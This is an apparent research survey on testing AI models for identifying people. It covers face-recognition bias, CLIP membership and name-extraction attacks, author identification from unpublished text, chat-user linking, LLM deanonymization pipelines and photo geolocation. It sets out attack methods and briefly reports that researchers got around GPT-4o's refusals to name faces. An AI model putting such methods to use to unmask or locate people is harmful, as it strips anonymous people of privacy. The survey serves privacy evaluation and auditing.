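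One of the two test sets, Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), has 6,000 pairs for each of four groups. All eight models had their highest equal error rate (EER) for African faces. FaceLLM-8B was the most accurate overall, but its EER was 35% for African faces and 21% for Asian ones.

Those figures use a separate threshold for each group, which a real system would rarely do. With a single threshold, FaceLLM-8B's false match rate was 4.76 times as high in the worst-affected group as in the least-affected one, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. These imply rates of about 61% and 13%.

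The results differed on the other test set, IJB-C, where five of the eight models had their highest EER for white faces. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, had an EER of 9.1% for white faces and 6.3% for African faces. However, the sample contained only about 670 comparisons between African faces, which gives a margin of error of at least ±2 points. RFW has enough pairs to establish its larger differences much more firmly.

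The form of the question can also change which group a model appears to recognize best. When Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel asked Qwen2-VL-7B for yes-or-no answers on RFW, it was most accurate for white faces, at 77%, compared with 66% for Asian faces. When Öztürk and colleagues asked the same model for scores, Asian faces had the lowest EER, at 24%, compared with 35% for white faces. African faces had the worst results in both tests. A yes-or-no answer has a built-in threshold that may suit one group better than another, whereas the EER is calculated with a separate threshold for each group.

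Similar error rates across groups may only mean that a model is bad at the task. Ovis1.5 had nearly equal false match rates for all four groups on RFW, but its overall EER was 49%, hardly better than guessing.

None of the eight models would be much use for searching a large gallery. At a false match rate of 0.1% on IJB-C, the best true match rate was 26.39%, and three models' scores were too coarse to set a threshold for that false match rate.

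### The identity inference attack

*Does CLIP Know My Face?* uses naming to test whether a person was in a model's training data. Its "identity inference attack" requires several photos of the person, their real name and access to the model's similarity scores. It has four steps:

1. List 1,000 candidate names, including the real one, and put each into 21 caption templates, such as a caption stating that the image is a photo of that person.
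2. For one photo and one template, record the name whose caption the model scores as most similar to the photo.
3. Repeat this for up to 30 photos of the person, and take the most frequent name as that template's vote.
4. Count the templates that voted for the real name. If the count reaches a threshold τ, conclude that the training data included photos of this person with their name.

In the experiments τ was 1, so a single correct vote was enough. The reasoning is that a model without such training examples would be no more likely to choose the real name than any of the 999 others.

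The best evidence comes from CLIP models whose training data the researchers controlled. They added 75 named photos of each of 100 celebrities to the name-free Conceptual Captions set. These photos made up about 0.3% of the resulting 2.8 million image-text pairs. Another 100 celebrities, who had no named photos in the set, served as a comparison group. The attack correctly identified over 95% of the included celebrities as present in the training data and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the others.

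Fewer photos made detection harder. The attack detected about two in three people with 10 training photos each, and about one in four with a single photo.

The same attack on models trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million pairs, detected over 69% of 144 people who each appeared fewer than 300 times. It produced no false positives, but the comparison group had only eight people, because nearly every celebrity the researchers checked was in the data. An attack that wrongly flagged 30% of absent people would still have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on eight people.

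### Finding a name nobody supplied

In the identity inference attack, the tester already has the person's name. *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, by Webster and Furon, studies a harder task, in which the tester has only photos and the model must select the name from about a million, mostly from Wikipedia's pages on living people. The method counts how often the model selects each name and gives an answer only if the leading name is far enough ahead of the runner-up. Raising the required lead produces fewer but more reliable names.

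The most vulnerable CLIP model named about 33% of roughly 8,000 people with several hundred photos per person, while keeping 99.5% of its answers correct. With 10 photos per person, it named about 19%. Results varied widely between models, and bigger models were not consistently more vulnerable. A few confident errors can make a model look almost harmless. One model named under 1% of people when 99.5% of its answers had to be correct, but 39% when 5% could be wrong.

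Some multimodal models can suggest names for people in photos without a list of candidates. After Webster and Furon got around its refusals, GPT-4o saw one photo of each of 4,000 people and included the right name among about 10 guesses for 52.5% of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for 33.5%. Many of the other guesses were invented or wrong. After a CLIP model filtered the guesses, GPT-4o had names for 22% of the people, and 95% of those names were correct.

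These people were well known, and fame strongly affects accuracy. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) used the number of photos of a person in LFW as a rough measure of their presence on the web. CLIP named 16.0% of people with one photo and 87.1% of those with more than 50. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on which people the evaluator chose.

Accuracy also depends on the training data and the form of the test. When choosing among 500 celebrities, CLIP was right 88.7% of the time, MetaCLIP 70.1% and SigLIP 47.0%. Webster and Furon cite SigLIP as an example of work that advertises the removal of personally identifiable information, which might partly explain its lower score. Rubab and colleagues also ran an open-set test in which only half the people were on the list. At a threshold where CLIP gave names to 1% of the photos of unlisted people, it correctly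 named 55.5% of the photos of listed people.

CLIP can also help match names to face embeddings from systems that never learned any names. Rubab and colleagues used photos of other people to fit a linear map from a specialist face recogniser's embeddings to CLIP's. They then used CLIP's text encoder to choose among the 500 names, and with the best recogniser this gave the right name 63.0% of the time. A database of face embeddings without names may therefore be less anonymous than it looks, at least for celebrities.

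### Does a correct name prove that the person was in the training data?

*Does CLIP Know My Face?* argues that false positives are very unlikely because a model guessing at random would have to predict the right name for many photos. But a model's guesses for different photos of the same person are not independent. If it associates a certain kind of face with a certain name, it may predict that name for every photo.

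If the model settles on one arbitrary name for each template, then with 1,000 names and 21 templates, the chance of at least one correct vote could be as high as 1 − 0.999²¹, or about 2.1%. The measured rate of under 1.8% is consistent with this, so it does not show that voting across photos makes false positives much rarer. A higher τ would help only if the templates' votes are somewhat independent.

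A model can also use clues in the names to choose the right one without recognising the person. The attack's false names combined common American first names and surnames, so if the real name is the only Indian one on the list, a model could choose it for an Indian face. First names can also suggest a person's sex, and they can suggest age because they go in and out of fashion.

Webster and Furon found signs of this problem when they repeated the attack on about 7,000 people whose names appeared in the training captions and 1,000 others. At a false positive rate of 0.25%, the original attack detected 14% to 21% of the people in the training data, depending on the model. Using the million Wikipedia names raised this to between 25% and 36%, even with only 10 photos per person. They think the more varied list helped because it left fewer real names that stood out by ethnicity or sex. The exact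 percentages are uncertain, since a 0.25% false positive rate among 1,000 people means only two or three false positives.

Hair, clothing and background can also help a model identify people. Webster and Furon tested a model whose developers had blurred faces in its training images to protect privacy. It could still name 36% of people with 95% precision. This fell to 2% when the test photos were cropped tightly to the face, so the model relied heavily on what surrounded the face. For a model trained without blurring, the same cropping reduced the figure only from 45% to 26%. Both models scored close to zero when faces in the test photos were heavily blurred, which suggests that even the first model needed some information from the face and that the blurring in its training data was too weak.

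The strength of the conclusion from a positive result also depends on how likely the person was to be in the data before the test. In the controlled experiment, positive results were about 53 times as common for included people as for excluded ones (0.95 / 0.018). If inclusion and exclusion were equally likely before the test, a positive result raises the probability of inclusion to 98%. If only 1 in 100 similar people were included, the probability rises to about 35%. A negative result is weak evidence of absence, because the data may contain photos of the person without their name, which give the model little opportunity to connect the two.

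*Does CLIP Know My Face?* suggests using the attack as evidence in court. Webster and Furon cite the objection that nobody can guarantee a low false positive rate for this kind of test without knowing the training data. For a claim about a particular person, the false names should at least match the real one in origin, sex and generation, and the tester should run the same procedure on similar people known to be absent from the data. If the model picks the correct name from a well-matched list, that is good evidence that it connects the face with the name. This may be enough to show a privacy risk even if the source of the connection is unclear.

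### Some models name almost nobody

Training on web images does not guarantee that a model can name famous people. Shahgir and colleagues asked InternVL3.5-14B to name 21 celebrities, with four images of each. It correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four images and Cristiano Ronaldo in one. It never named the other 18, who included Lionel Messi, Jackie Chan and Yao Ming. The 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions were similarly limited.

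InternVL3.5-14B named none of the 14 East Asian celebrities, while Qwen3-VL-2B, a much smaller model, named 10 of them at least once from the same kind of image. Some likenesses may have been poor, because the image generator had altered each celebrity's pose, clothes and hair, but the smaller model's results show that this cannot be the main reason for the failures. Evasive answers do not explain much either, since only 10 of InternVL3.5-14B's 84 answers were that it could not identify the person.

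Most of its other answers were wrong names, and many belonged to people of the same ethnicity as the person shown. For members of the Korean band BTS, it usually named other Korean celebrities. Such guesses could produce a false positive in an identity inference attack if the list contained only one Korean name.

Shahgir and colleagues did not establish why InternVL3.5 fails. Its training data may have contained few names, later training may have weakened the connection between names and faces, as deliberate unlearning can, or the image encoder may preserve too little detail. Testing only the model's answers cannot distinguish these explanations. Only the last would suggest that its embeddings are also poor at matching strangers.

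## Testing language models for author identification

In April 2026, several people reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could name them from writing they had never published. One was the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave three chatbots a series of unpublished texts and asked who had written them. Piper's article in The Argument gives these answers:

| Piper's text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
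|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a column on a political TV series (125 words) | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a school pupil | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

Piper tried to rule out leaks from the account. Memory was off, the account held no personal details, and the chats ran in incognito mode. A friend got the same result on a different computer, and Piper got it again through the API, which software uses to connect to the model directly instead of through the chat app.

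Claude could not identify Piper's friends who publish little under their real names, but some of its wrong guesses were people those friends knew. Given one friend's messages from a Discord channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper. When given more passages, it named more mutual friends. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from their subculture. Shared interests would have the same effect, and if Claude can recognize only a few writers from a small community, its wrong guesses will often be people the real author knows.

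### Attempts to repeat the test

Stevens used a newly written description of a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which Stevens had published almost nothing. Claude still gave the right name, but did not when it saw only the request. However, the request included a statement that Claude had already recognised this person's published writing in other tests, which excludes everyone who has published nothing. The test also worked about 90% of the time on one day but about 15% on the next.

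Other people had mixed results. One tried Opus 4.7 and 4.6 a total of four times and never got the right name. Another got the right name for four of eight texts, and thought Claude had relied on their subject matter. Such reports can't provide a success rate, because people have more reason to write about it when Claude names them correctly.

Järviniemi, a Finnish mathematician who posts on the forum LessWrong, counted repeated attempts in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*. All the texts were about a month old and had never been online.

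| Järviniemi's text | Opus 4.7 correct | Opus 4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two short messages, translated from Finnish | 12 of 30 | 3 of 6 |
| 500 words in English on a bot for a card game | "consistently" | 0 of 6 |
| 500 words in English on the philosophy of science | "consistently" | 0 of 6 |
| 300 words in Finnish, a mathematical proof | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

For the two short messages, 17 of the other 18 answers were Kaj Sotala, another Finn on LessWrong. Rauno Arike, an Estonian researcher, then tried a similar test with pairs of messages. Claude named Arike in 7 of 10 attempts when one message mentioned MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, but in only 1 of 10 with each of two other pairs. When Arike changed "Estonia" to "Finland" in the successful pair, half of the answers became Järviniemi. With texts this short, a single fact can change which name Claude gives.

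### Newer models and thousands of texts

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 18,677 texts, one at a time, and asked who wrote each. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Most of the texts were peer reviews that had never been public, written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. To protect the 3,342 reviewers, the team member who co-chaired the conference's programme ran that part alone. The rest were other private reviews or writing that appeared online after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026.

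| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% |
| Private reviews by team members and two students | 398 | 56% | 41% |
| New papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 90 | 46% | 43% |
| New Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31% | 17% |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, so the ability is improving quickly. Among the other models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon named 38% of the ICML reviewers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

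Accuracy depends above all on how much of a person's writing the model is likely to have learned from. Fable 5.2 named the user for 2% of Reddit comments by people who had not posted in the same community over the previous year, and for 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts there. It named the writer for 4% of new short stories by people without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and for every story by people with over 10,000 ratings. This matches Piper's experience with friends who publish little.

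A model's rating of how familiar a person's name is can predict whether it will identify their anonymous writing. In a separate test, Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name and asked it to rate the name's familiarity from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. For Reddit users, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted success better than the number of posts did. An auditor can use such ratings to estimate who is at risk of being identified without showing the model any anonymous text.

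The familiarity results may also explain why some replications were erratic. When the team ran the Reddit test five times with Fable 5.2, it got 25% of the comments right every time and 63% wrong every time. Results for the remaining 12% or so varied from run to run. Someone whose writing falls in that last group could be identified one day and not the next, so a single attempt is weak evidence of whether the model can identify them.

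Raising the reasoning effort improved identification most for authors who were slightly familiar to the model. On the 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. That is a small sample, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts. A test at low effort can therefore miss much of a model's ability to identify authors.

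The models had to name someone from an unlimited set of people, so it matters whether their stated confidence reflects how likely they are to be right. When Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence. These figures apply to the mix of authors in the test. If an employer pastes in an anonymous complaint by someone who has never published anything, the right name is probably not available to the model, so any name it gives will probably be wrong.

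### What besides style could explain a correct name?

A text's topic can suggest who wrote it, whatever its style. For example, a column about political television is likely to be by a political columnist. To test how well a model can identify authors from topic alone, Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the same problem. One of the two was an author for 12% of the papers when Opus had five keywords, and for 53% when it had the title and abstract. When Opus had the full text and the usual request to name the author, it was right for 76%.

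The difference between 53% and 76% does not measure style, because a full paper also contains more information about its subject and may cite its authors' earlier work. Such citations help a great deal. In published reviews from other fields, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of the others. Rewriting a text is a better test of style, because it changes the style and keeps most of the content. Style seems to matter much more for reviews than for papers, since Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% when Gemini 4 Argon rewrote the team's private reviews, but only from 35% to 31% for rewritten papers.

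An evaluator needs several people's writing on the same subject to separate topic from style properly. If a dozen jiu-jitsu players with public writing described Stevens's move, and Claude named Stevens only for Stevens's version, the topic could not explain the identification. Järviniemi used a simpler test, deleting the end of the philosophy text bit by bit. Removing one oddly phrased sentence cut the hits from 6 of 12 to 0 of 12, which Järviniemi takes as a sign that Claude uses style. But that sentence also had content, and any deletion leaves less evidence. Deleting other sentences of the same length would have been a useful check.

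**Account settings.** Chat apps may give the model information that the user doesn't see. One reader of Piper's article got wrong names at first, most of them writers listed in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the preferences, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Another user found an approximate location in the hidden instructions of an incognito chat. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, a coding app quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. Testers can control for this by using the API with no saved instructions and no web search, preferably from someone else's account. Piper's checks and Järviniemi's set-up make this explanation unlikely for their results.

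**A prior towards certain people.** Another reader suggested that Claude had learned that Piper likes to ask chatbots to guess authors, and so tries Piper first. Bayes' theorem shows how this could work. For Piper and some other writer B,

P(Piper | text) / P(B | text) = [P(Piper) / P(B)] × [p(text | Piper) / p(text | B)].

The first ratio on the right is the probability the model assigns to Piper divided by the probability it assigns to B, before it is given the text. If this ratio is 50, the answer will still be Piper even when the text fits B ten times better.

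Claude seems to have a prior that favours certain names. When Järviniemi gave it a single bland sentence about a conversation with a relative and it did guess, its most common answer was Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger. It also wrongly suggested Piper for the friend's Discord messages. Researchers could test for this prior by submitting texts by many writers similar to Piper with the same request and counting how often the model wrongly answers "Piper". Nobody has published that count, so part of Piper's result may come from the prior.

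Repeating a few favourite names can't explain the ICML results, though. The reviewers wrote four or five reviews each on average, so always giving the same name would be right for about 0.03% of the reviews. Even guessing well which researchers are prominent would not get close to 55% without using the texts.

A model that has seen a text alongside its author's name can identify the author from memory. Testers can rule this out by using unpublished texts or texts written after the model's release. Järviniemi's one worry about memorisation was that Claude might have seen the code for the card game, which had gone online in January 2026, the month in which Claude's training data reportedly ends. With the paragraph about the game redacted, Claude still gave the right name in 6 of 6 attempts.

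To identify an author from memory, a model must remember the author's other writing. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only their usernames and the community. They then showed it the imitations without the names. It named the intended user from at least one of two imitations for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had both rated familiar and recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated familiar nor recognised. The model must have stored something about how the familiar users write or what they write about.

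### Why the model's reasons are poor evidence

Piper found many of the explanations nonsensical. Claude justified one answer by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film under review, which Piper doubts. ChatGPT wrote that the college essay was clearly by someone who would later explain complex policy.

When a model explains its answer after naming an author, it predicts words that fit both the text and the name. It could probably argue just as fluently for someone else, which an evaluator can check by supplying a wrong name and asking for the reasons. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, as the gains from higher effort suggest, but may still leave out what most influenced it.

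In a related task, Desai and colleagues had models judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and tested whether one reason given for these verdicts affected them. Opus 5.5 sometimes justified a verdict of human authorship by citing a date in the text from before the era of language models. But when the team changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they repeated the request, so the dates had little effect on those verdicts. The new dates did affect DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which changed 29 of its verdicts on who had supplied the ideas, now attributing the ideas to AI.

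A model's explanation can be accurate without being the reason for its answer. Gemini 4 Argon, using Google Search, found support for 96% of the checkable claims in a sample of explanations for ICML reviews. Explanations can also help predict errors. Fable 5.2 was right less often when its explanation referred to the review's structure, and more often when it mentioned earlier research. An evaluator can use such patterns to decide which answers to trust, but should not take a list of stylistic clues as proof that the model used them.

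### Matching texts by unknown people

A model can match an anonymous text to others of known authorship, as it can with voices and faces. The early results for texts were modest. In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) gave models one machine-learning abstract and asked them to pick another by the same author from a list. With 20 papers by two authors, GPT-4-turbo's first choice was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing. With 50 papers by five authors, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 18% for guessing, and 53% of the time when they told it to ignore the topic and look at the language.

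That drop suggests that GPT-4-turbo had relied partly on topic, but the evidence is weak because the test used only ten groups of authors. In a similar test with papers by their first authors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87% with the normal instructions and 90% when told to ignore the topic. A model may also still use the topic after being told to ignore it.

Wen and colleagues controlled better for topic, using opinion articles of about 1,000 words from *The Guardian*. Pairs by the same author covered different topics, and pairs by different authors covered the same topic. GPT-4-turbo recognised 51% of the same-author pairs, and 74% of the pairs it accepted were correct, which implies that it also accepted about 18% of the different-author pairs. Kimi, another commercial model, did no better than guessing. Both models are now old, and it is an open question how current models would do on this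 test.

Giving the model measurements of writing style can help it identify authors. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent on GPT-4.1 that computes features such as average sentence length, vocabulary size and punctuation, then prompts the model to compare news articles using these numbers. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of an author's articles that the agent finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

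| Possible authors | Model alone | With measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | not reported | 0.36 |

Half of the test articles were by unrelated writers, so random guessing with one possible author would score 0.50. The agent had profiles built from up to 500 articles per author. GPT-4.1 alone, with only five or ten samples and no profiles, also scored 0.50 because it nearly always judged that two articles differed in style.

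In the hardest version, where the agent had to find the author in a large database, its first choice was right for only 7.8% of articles. When the author was on its shortlist, it picked the right name 12.5% of the time. The design does not separate a journalist's own habits from the newspaper's house style, so the measurements may reflect both.

Conversations with chatbots are much shorter than news articles, but they can be linked too. Some services pass prompts to companies such as OpenAI without the users' names or addresses. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) asked whether a provider could still recognise returning users by comparing new conversations with old ones. For each new conversation, they looked for the closest earlier one, mostly using Gemini Embedding 2, a general-purpose text encoder.

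| | Coding chats (SWE-Chat) | General chats (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the collection | 146 | 25,357 |
| Median length of a conversation | 58 words | 45 words |
| Known users in the test | about 30 | about 500–1,500 |
| Known users recognised | about 50–75% | up to about 10% |
| Random guessing | at most 5% | at most 1% |

The test was open-set, meaning that some users had no earlier conversations to match. The threshold allowed false matches for at most 10% of these users. A user counted as recognised if the attack correctly linked any one of their conversations, so most of a recognised user's conversations may have stayed anonymous. There were about 30 coders, so each one accounts for about three percentage points of the coders' recognition rate.

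Pham and colleagues removed file paths, web addresses and the names of users and projects, but people who return to the same software project still write about the same things. Rewriting the prompts in a different style hardly reduced the success rate. Both points suggest that much of the success comes from recognising content. Users who want to stay anonymous are still at risk, but the result is weak evidence of an ability to recognise style.

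### A benchmark that nobody has built

The LessWrong essay *Truesight* proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, that would combine many of the missing controls. Models would have to infer an author's traits, such as native language or profession, and choose the author of a short text from a list. Evaluators would repeat each task after masking names and places, normalising punctuation, shuffling sentences or paraphrasing the text. If accuracy stayed high after masking but dropped sharply after paraphrasing, the models would probably be relying on style.

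The proposal also separates public authors, whose writing the model may have learned, from private ones recruited for the test. To get around refusals, evaluators would either have the model choose from fixed options or measure the probability it gives each one. They would compare the results with those of guessing, conventional stylometry and human judges. The essay's author had done none of this work and did not expect to do any for at least a year.

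TruesightBench would be good at showing what a model uses to identify an author. It would be less informative about the danger to anonymous writers, because it deliberately limits identification to closed sets of candidates. Masking names also won't remove every clue. Piper's college essay described competitive debating, which Piper admits may have been a clue, and name-masking software would leave that in.

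### Detective work with disclosed facts

Over the years, an anonymous account often reveals its owner's city, job and hobbies, and a model can use these details to identify the owner without recognizing their writing style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on people who had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tried to match the accounts again.

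Their system uses a language model to summarise each account as a biography. An encoder then finds the 100 accounts whose biographies are most similar to a given LinkedIn profile. A second language model selects the most likely match or none. A third checks the selected pair and gives a confidence score, so the attacker can discard doubtful matches.

With 1,000 candidate accounts, the system correctly matched 68% of the people at 90% precision, meaning nine out of ten matches were right. With 89,000 candidates, it still matched 55%. At 99% precision, it matched 45%, compared with 0.1% for an older method based on Narayanan and Shmatikov's work with film ratings.

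Because the system compares biographies, most traces of style are gone before the matching starts. The role of facts is even clearer in another of the team's experiments, which split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles containing only titles, opinions and dates. At 90% precision, the system matched the two profiles for 3% of users whose profiles had one film in common, and for 48% of those with ten or more.

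These users were easier to identify than most. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not hiding. Everyone in this test also had a matching account to find. If most of the people searched for had no account on the forum, a larger share of the matches would be false.

The team also tested an agent with web search on transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent appears to have correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, though the team could only check these matches by hand. Anyone who claims that a model "unmasked" someone should therefore specify whether it could search the web and how much the person had revealed. An agent with web search may find someone who has a detailed work history but no distinctive style, while a model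 without tools may recognise a prolific columnist from a paragraph with no personal facts.

### Recognising text written by AI

Models can also recognise machine authors, including their own developer's models. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, performing about as well as a leading commercial detector. When asked which company's model had written a text, Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers. It attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's output. Fable 5.2 named the exact model version for just one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Desai and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recognised and favoured their own writing,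 but also work in which recognition failed once researchers controlled for surface cues. Methods trained for the task face a similar difficulty when styles change. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to estimate how likely each family of models is to produce a given text. It chose the right family 74% of the time when both the kind of text and the model version were new to it, nine percentage points better than the best alternative.

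## Testing vision models for location identification

Unlike in tests of identifying people, an answer in a test of identifying places can be nearly right. For a photo taken in a suburb of Lyon, naming the wrong suburb is a much smaller mistake than naming Peru.

### What embeddings contain about location

Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested frozen encoders on 5,000 photos from Google Landmarks, a collection of pictures of tourist sites. They fitted a linear probe that predicts a photo's latitude and longitude from its embedding, and scored it by

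R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²,

where yᵢ is the true position of photo i, ŷᵢ is the predicted position and ȳ is the average position of all the photos. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1.

Researchers compared models trained on the same collection of web images, some with the captions and some without, to see what captions contribute.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Training examples seen | R² |
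|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-base | Captions | 87 million | 12.8 billion | 0.53 |
| MetaCLIP-large | Captions | 300 million | 12.8 billion | 0.70 |
| MetaCLIP-huge | Captions | 600 million | 12.8 billion | 0.73 |
| Web-SSL DINO | Images only | 300 million | 2 billion | 0.26 |
| Web-SSL DINO | Images only | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.39 |
| Web-SSL DINO | Images only | 7 billion | 8 billion | 0.56 |
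| Web-SSL MAE (fills in masked patches) | Images only | 300 million | 2 billion | 0.11 |
| Web-SSL MAE | Images only | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.14 |

At 300 million parameters, MetaCLIP scored 0.70 and DINO 0.26, but MetaCLIP was trained on over six times as many examples. The largest DINO model is a better comparison. It was trained on 8 billion examples and has 23 times as many parameters as MetaCLIP-large, but it scored only 0.56. Captions therefore seem to help a lot, though they aren't essential, since the largest DINO model, trained without them, scored slightly higher than the smallest MetaCLIP.

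The comparison does not show why captions help. Place names are the obvious candidate, but captions may also teach a model to read signs or distinguish architectural styles. On photos of signs and text, the probe found some location information in caption-trained models and hardly any in image-only models. Training a model on captions with the place names removed would help separate these explanations.

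Image-only models could contain the same information in a form that a linear probe misses. Locatelli and colleagues tested this by using a probe with one hidden layer, which did not significantly improve the results for any model. This makes it less likely that the linear probe missed information, although 5,000 photos are not many for training a more flexible probe.

Even the better probes were imprecise. For five caption-trained models, the median error on landmark photos was between 963 and 1,174 km. The error was lowest in Europe, which supplied most of the photos, and above 5,000 km in Oceania. The method may account for some of the error in Oceania, because the probe treats longitude as an ordinary number and so counts 179° east and 179° west as 358 degrees apart instead of 2.

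In multimodal language models, the result also depends on whether the input includes a question. When Gemma 3 received only a photo, R² fell in the later layers, in some cases below zero. When the input also included a question about the coordinates, R² stayed much higher, and in Qwen2.5-VL it rose to 0.88 on landmarks. An auditor who gives such a model only photos can miss information that the model would use when asked.

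Locatelli and colleagues also found some evidence that this information affects what a model writes. In one experiment, they took Qwen2.5-VL-3B's embedding of a photo of the Step Pyramid in Egypt and replaced the half of its numbers that mattered most to the probe with the corresponding numbers from a photo of the Trevi Fountain. The model then described the Step Pyramid as being in Rome. But the swap changed the location while keeping the landmark's name in at most 11% of 208 pairs of photos, so the two kinds of information are hard to separate.

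### Measuring error in kilometres

Testing a prompted model takes four steps. The evaluator removes the photo's metadata, which often includes GPS coordinates, and asks the model for a location. If the answer is a place name, mapping software converts it to coordinates. The evaluator then computes the great-circle distance, the shortest route over the Earth's surface, between the guess (φ₁, λ₁) and the true position (φ₂, λ₂):

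d = 2R · arcsin √[ sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) ].

Here φ is latitude and λ is longitude, both in radians, and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km.

Most papers report the share of guesses that fall within several distances of the true location. *Mission*, by Liu, Deng and colleagues, uses the common set of 1 km (street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent). The labels are rough, since several countries lie within 750 km of Luxembourg.

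Papers may also report the mean or median error, which can differ greatly. If six guesses in ten are 5 km off and the other four are 2,700 km off, the median is 5 km and the mean is 1,083 km. A few guesses on the wrong continent can dominate the mean, but the median doesn't depend on how far off the worst guesses are. Missing answers can distort the mean even more if an evaluator assigns them the largest possible error, about 20,000 km. One missing answer in ten then adds about 2,000 km to the mean.

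### Guessing the city from Street View

*GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) placed models at 1,200 points in Google Street View across 100 cities. Before guessing the location, a model could take up to eight actions, turning the camera or moving along the road. The table compares the five general-purpose models with six students who played 380 rounds.

| | Median error | Mean error | Right city | Right country |
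|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 5 km | 1,099 km | 50.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 182 km | 900 km | 34.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 402 km | 1,689 km | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 580 km | 1,779 km | 14.7% | 58.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 688 km | 2,181 km | 14.3% | 52.4% |
| Students | 996 km | 2,754 km | 7.1% | 36.6% |

Gemini had by far the lowest median error, but GPT-5 Mini had a lower mean error than Gemini because it chose the right country more often. Which model is the greater risk depends on whether an attacker needs to know the city or only the country.

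Gemini's median error of 5 km reflects how often it named the right city and doesn't show that it can usually find the street. Every test point was within two miles of the city's listed coordinates, so naming the right city was enough to get within a few kilometres. Gemini did this in 50.1% of rounds, just enough to bring the median into that range. When it was given four fixed views and could not move, it named the right city in 39.5% of rounds and its median error rose to 118.5 km.

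The human baseline is also modest. The students were beginner or intermediate players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from Street View, and the best had a mean error of 1,720 km. The models beat them, but the test included no expert players.

Choosing where to look helped Gemini. When the software picked Gemini's actions at random, Gemini named the right city in only 35.1% of rounds. Exploring was less useful when the first guess was far off. Across the models, the median first guess was 847 km off in rounds that ended with the right city and 2,341 km off in the others. Removing the limit on actions did not consistently improve results.

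### The kind of photo matters more than the choice of model

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four sets of images. The best model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of photos resembling social-media posts within 1 km. On Im2GPS3k, a standard set of about 3,000 photos from Flickr, it placed 19.1% within 1 km. On 500 street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 km.

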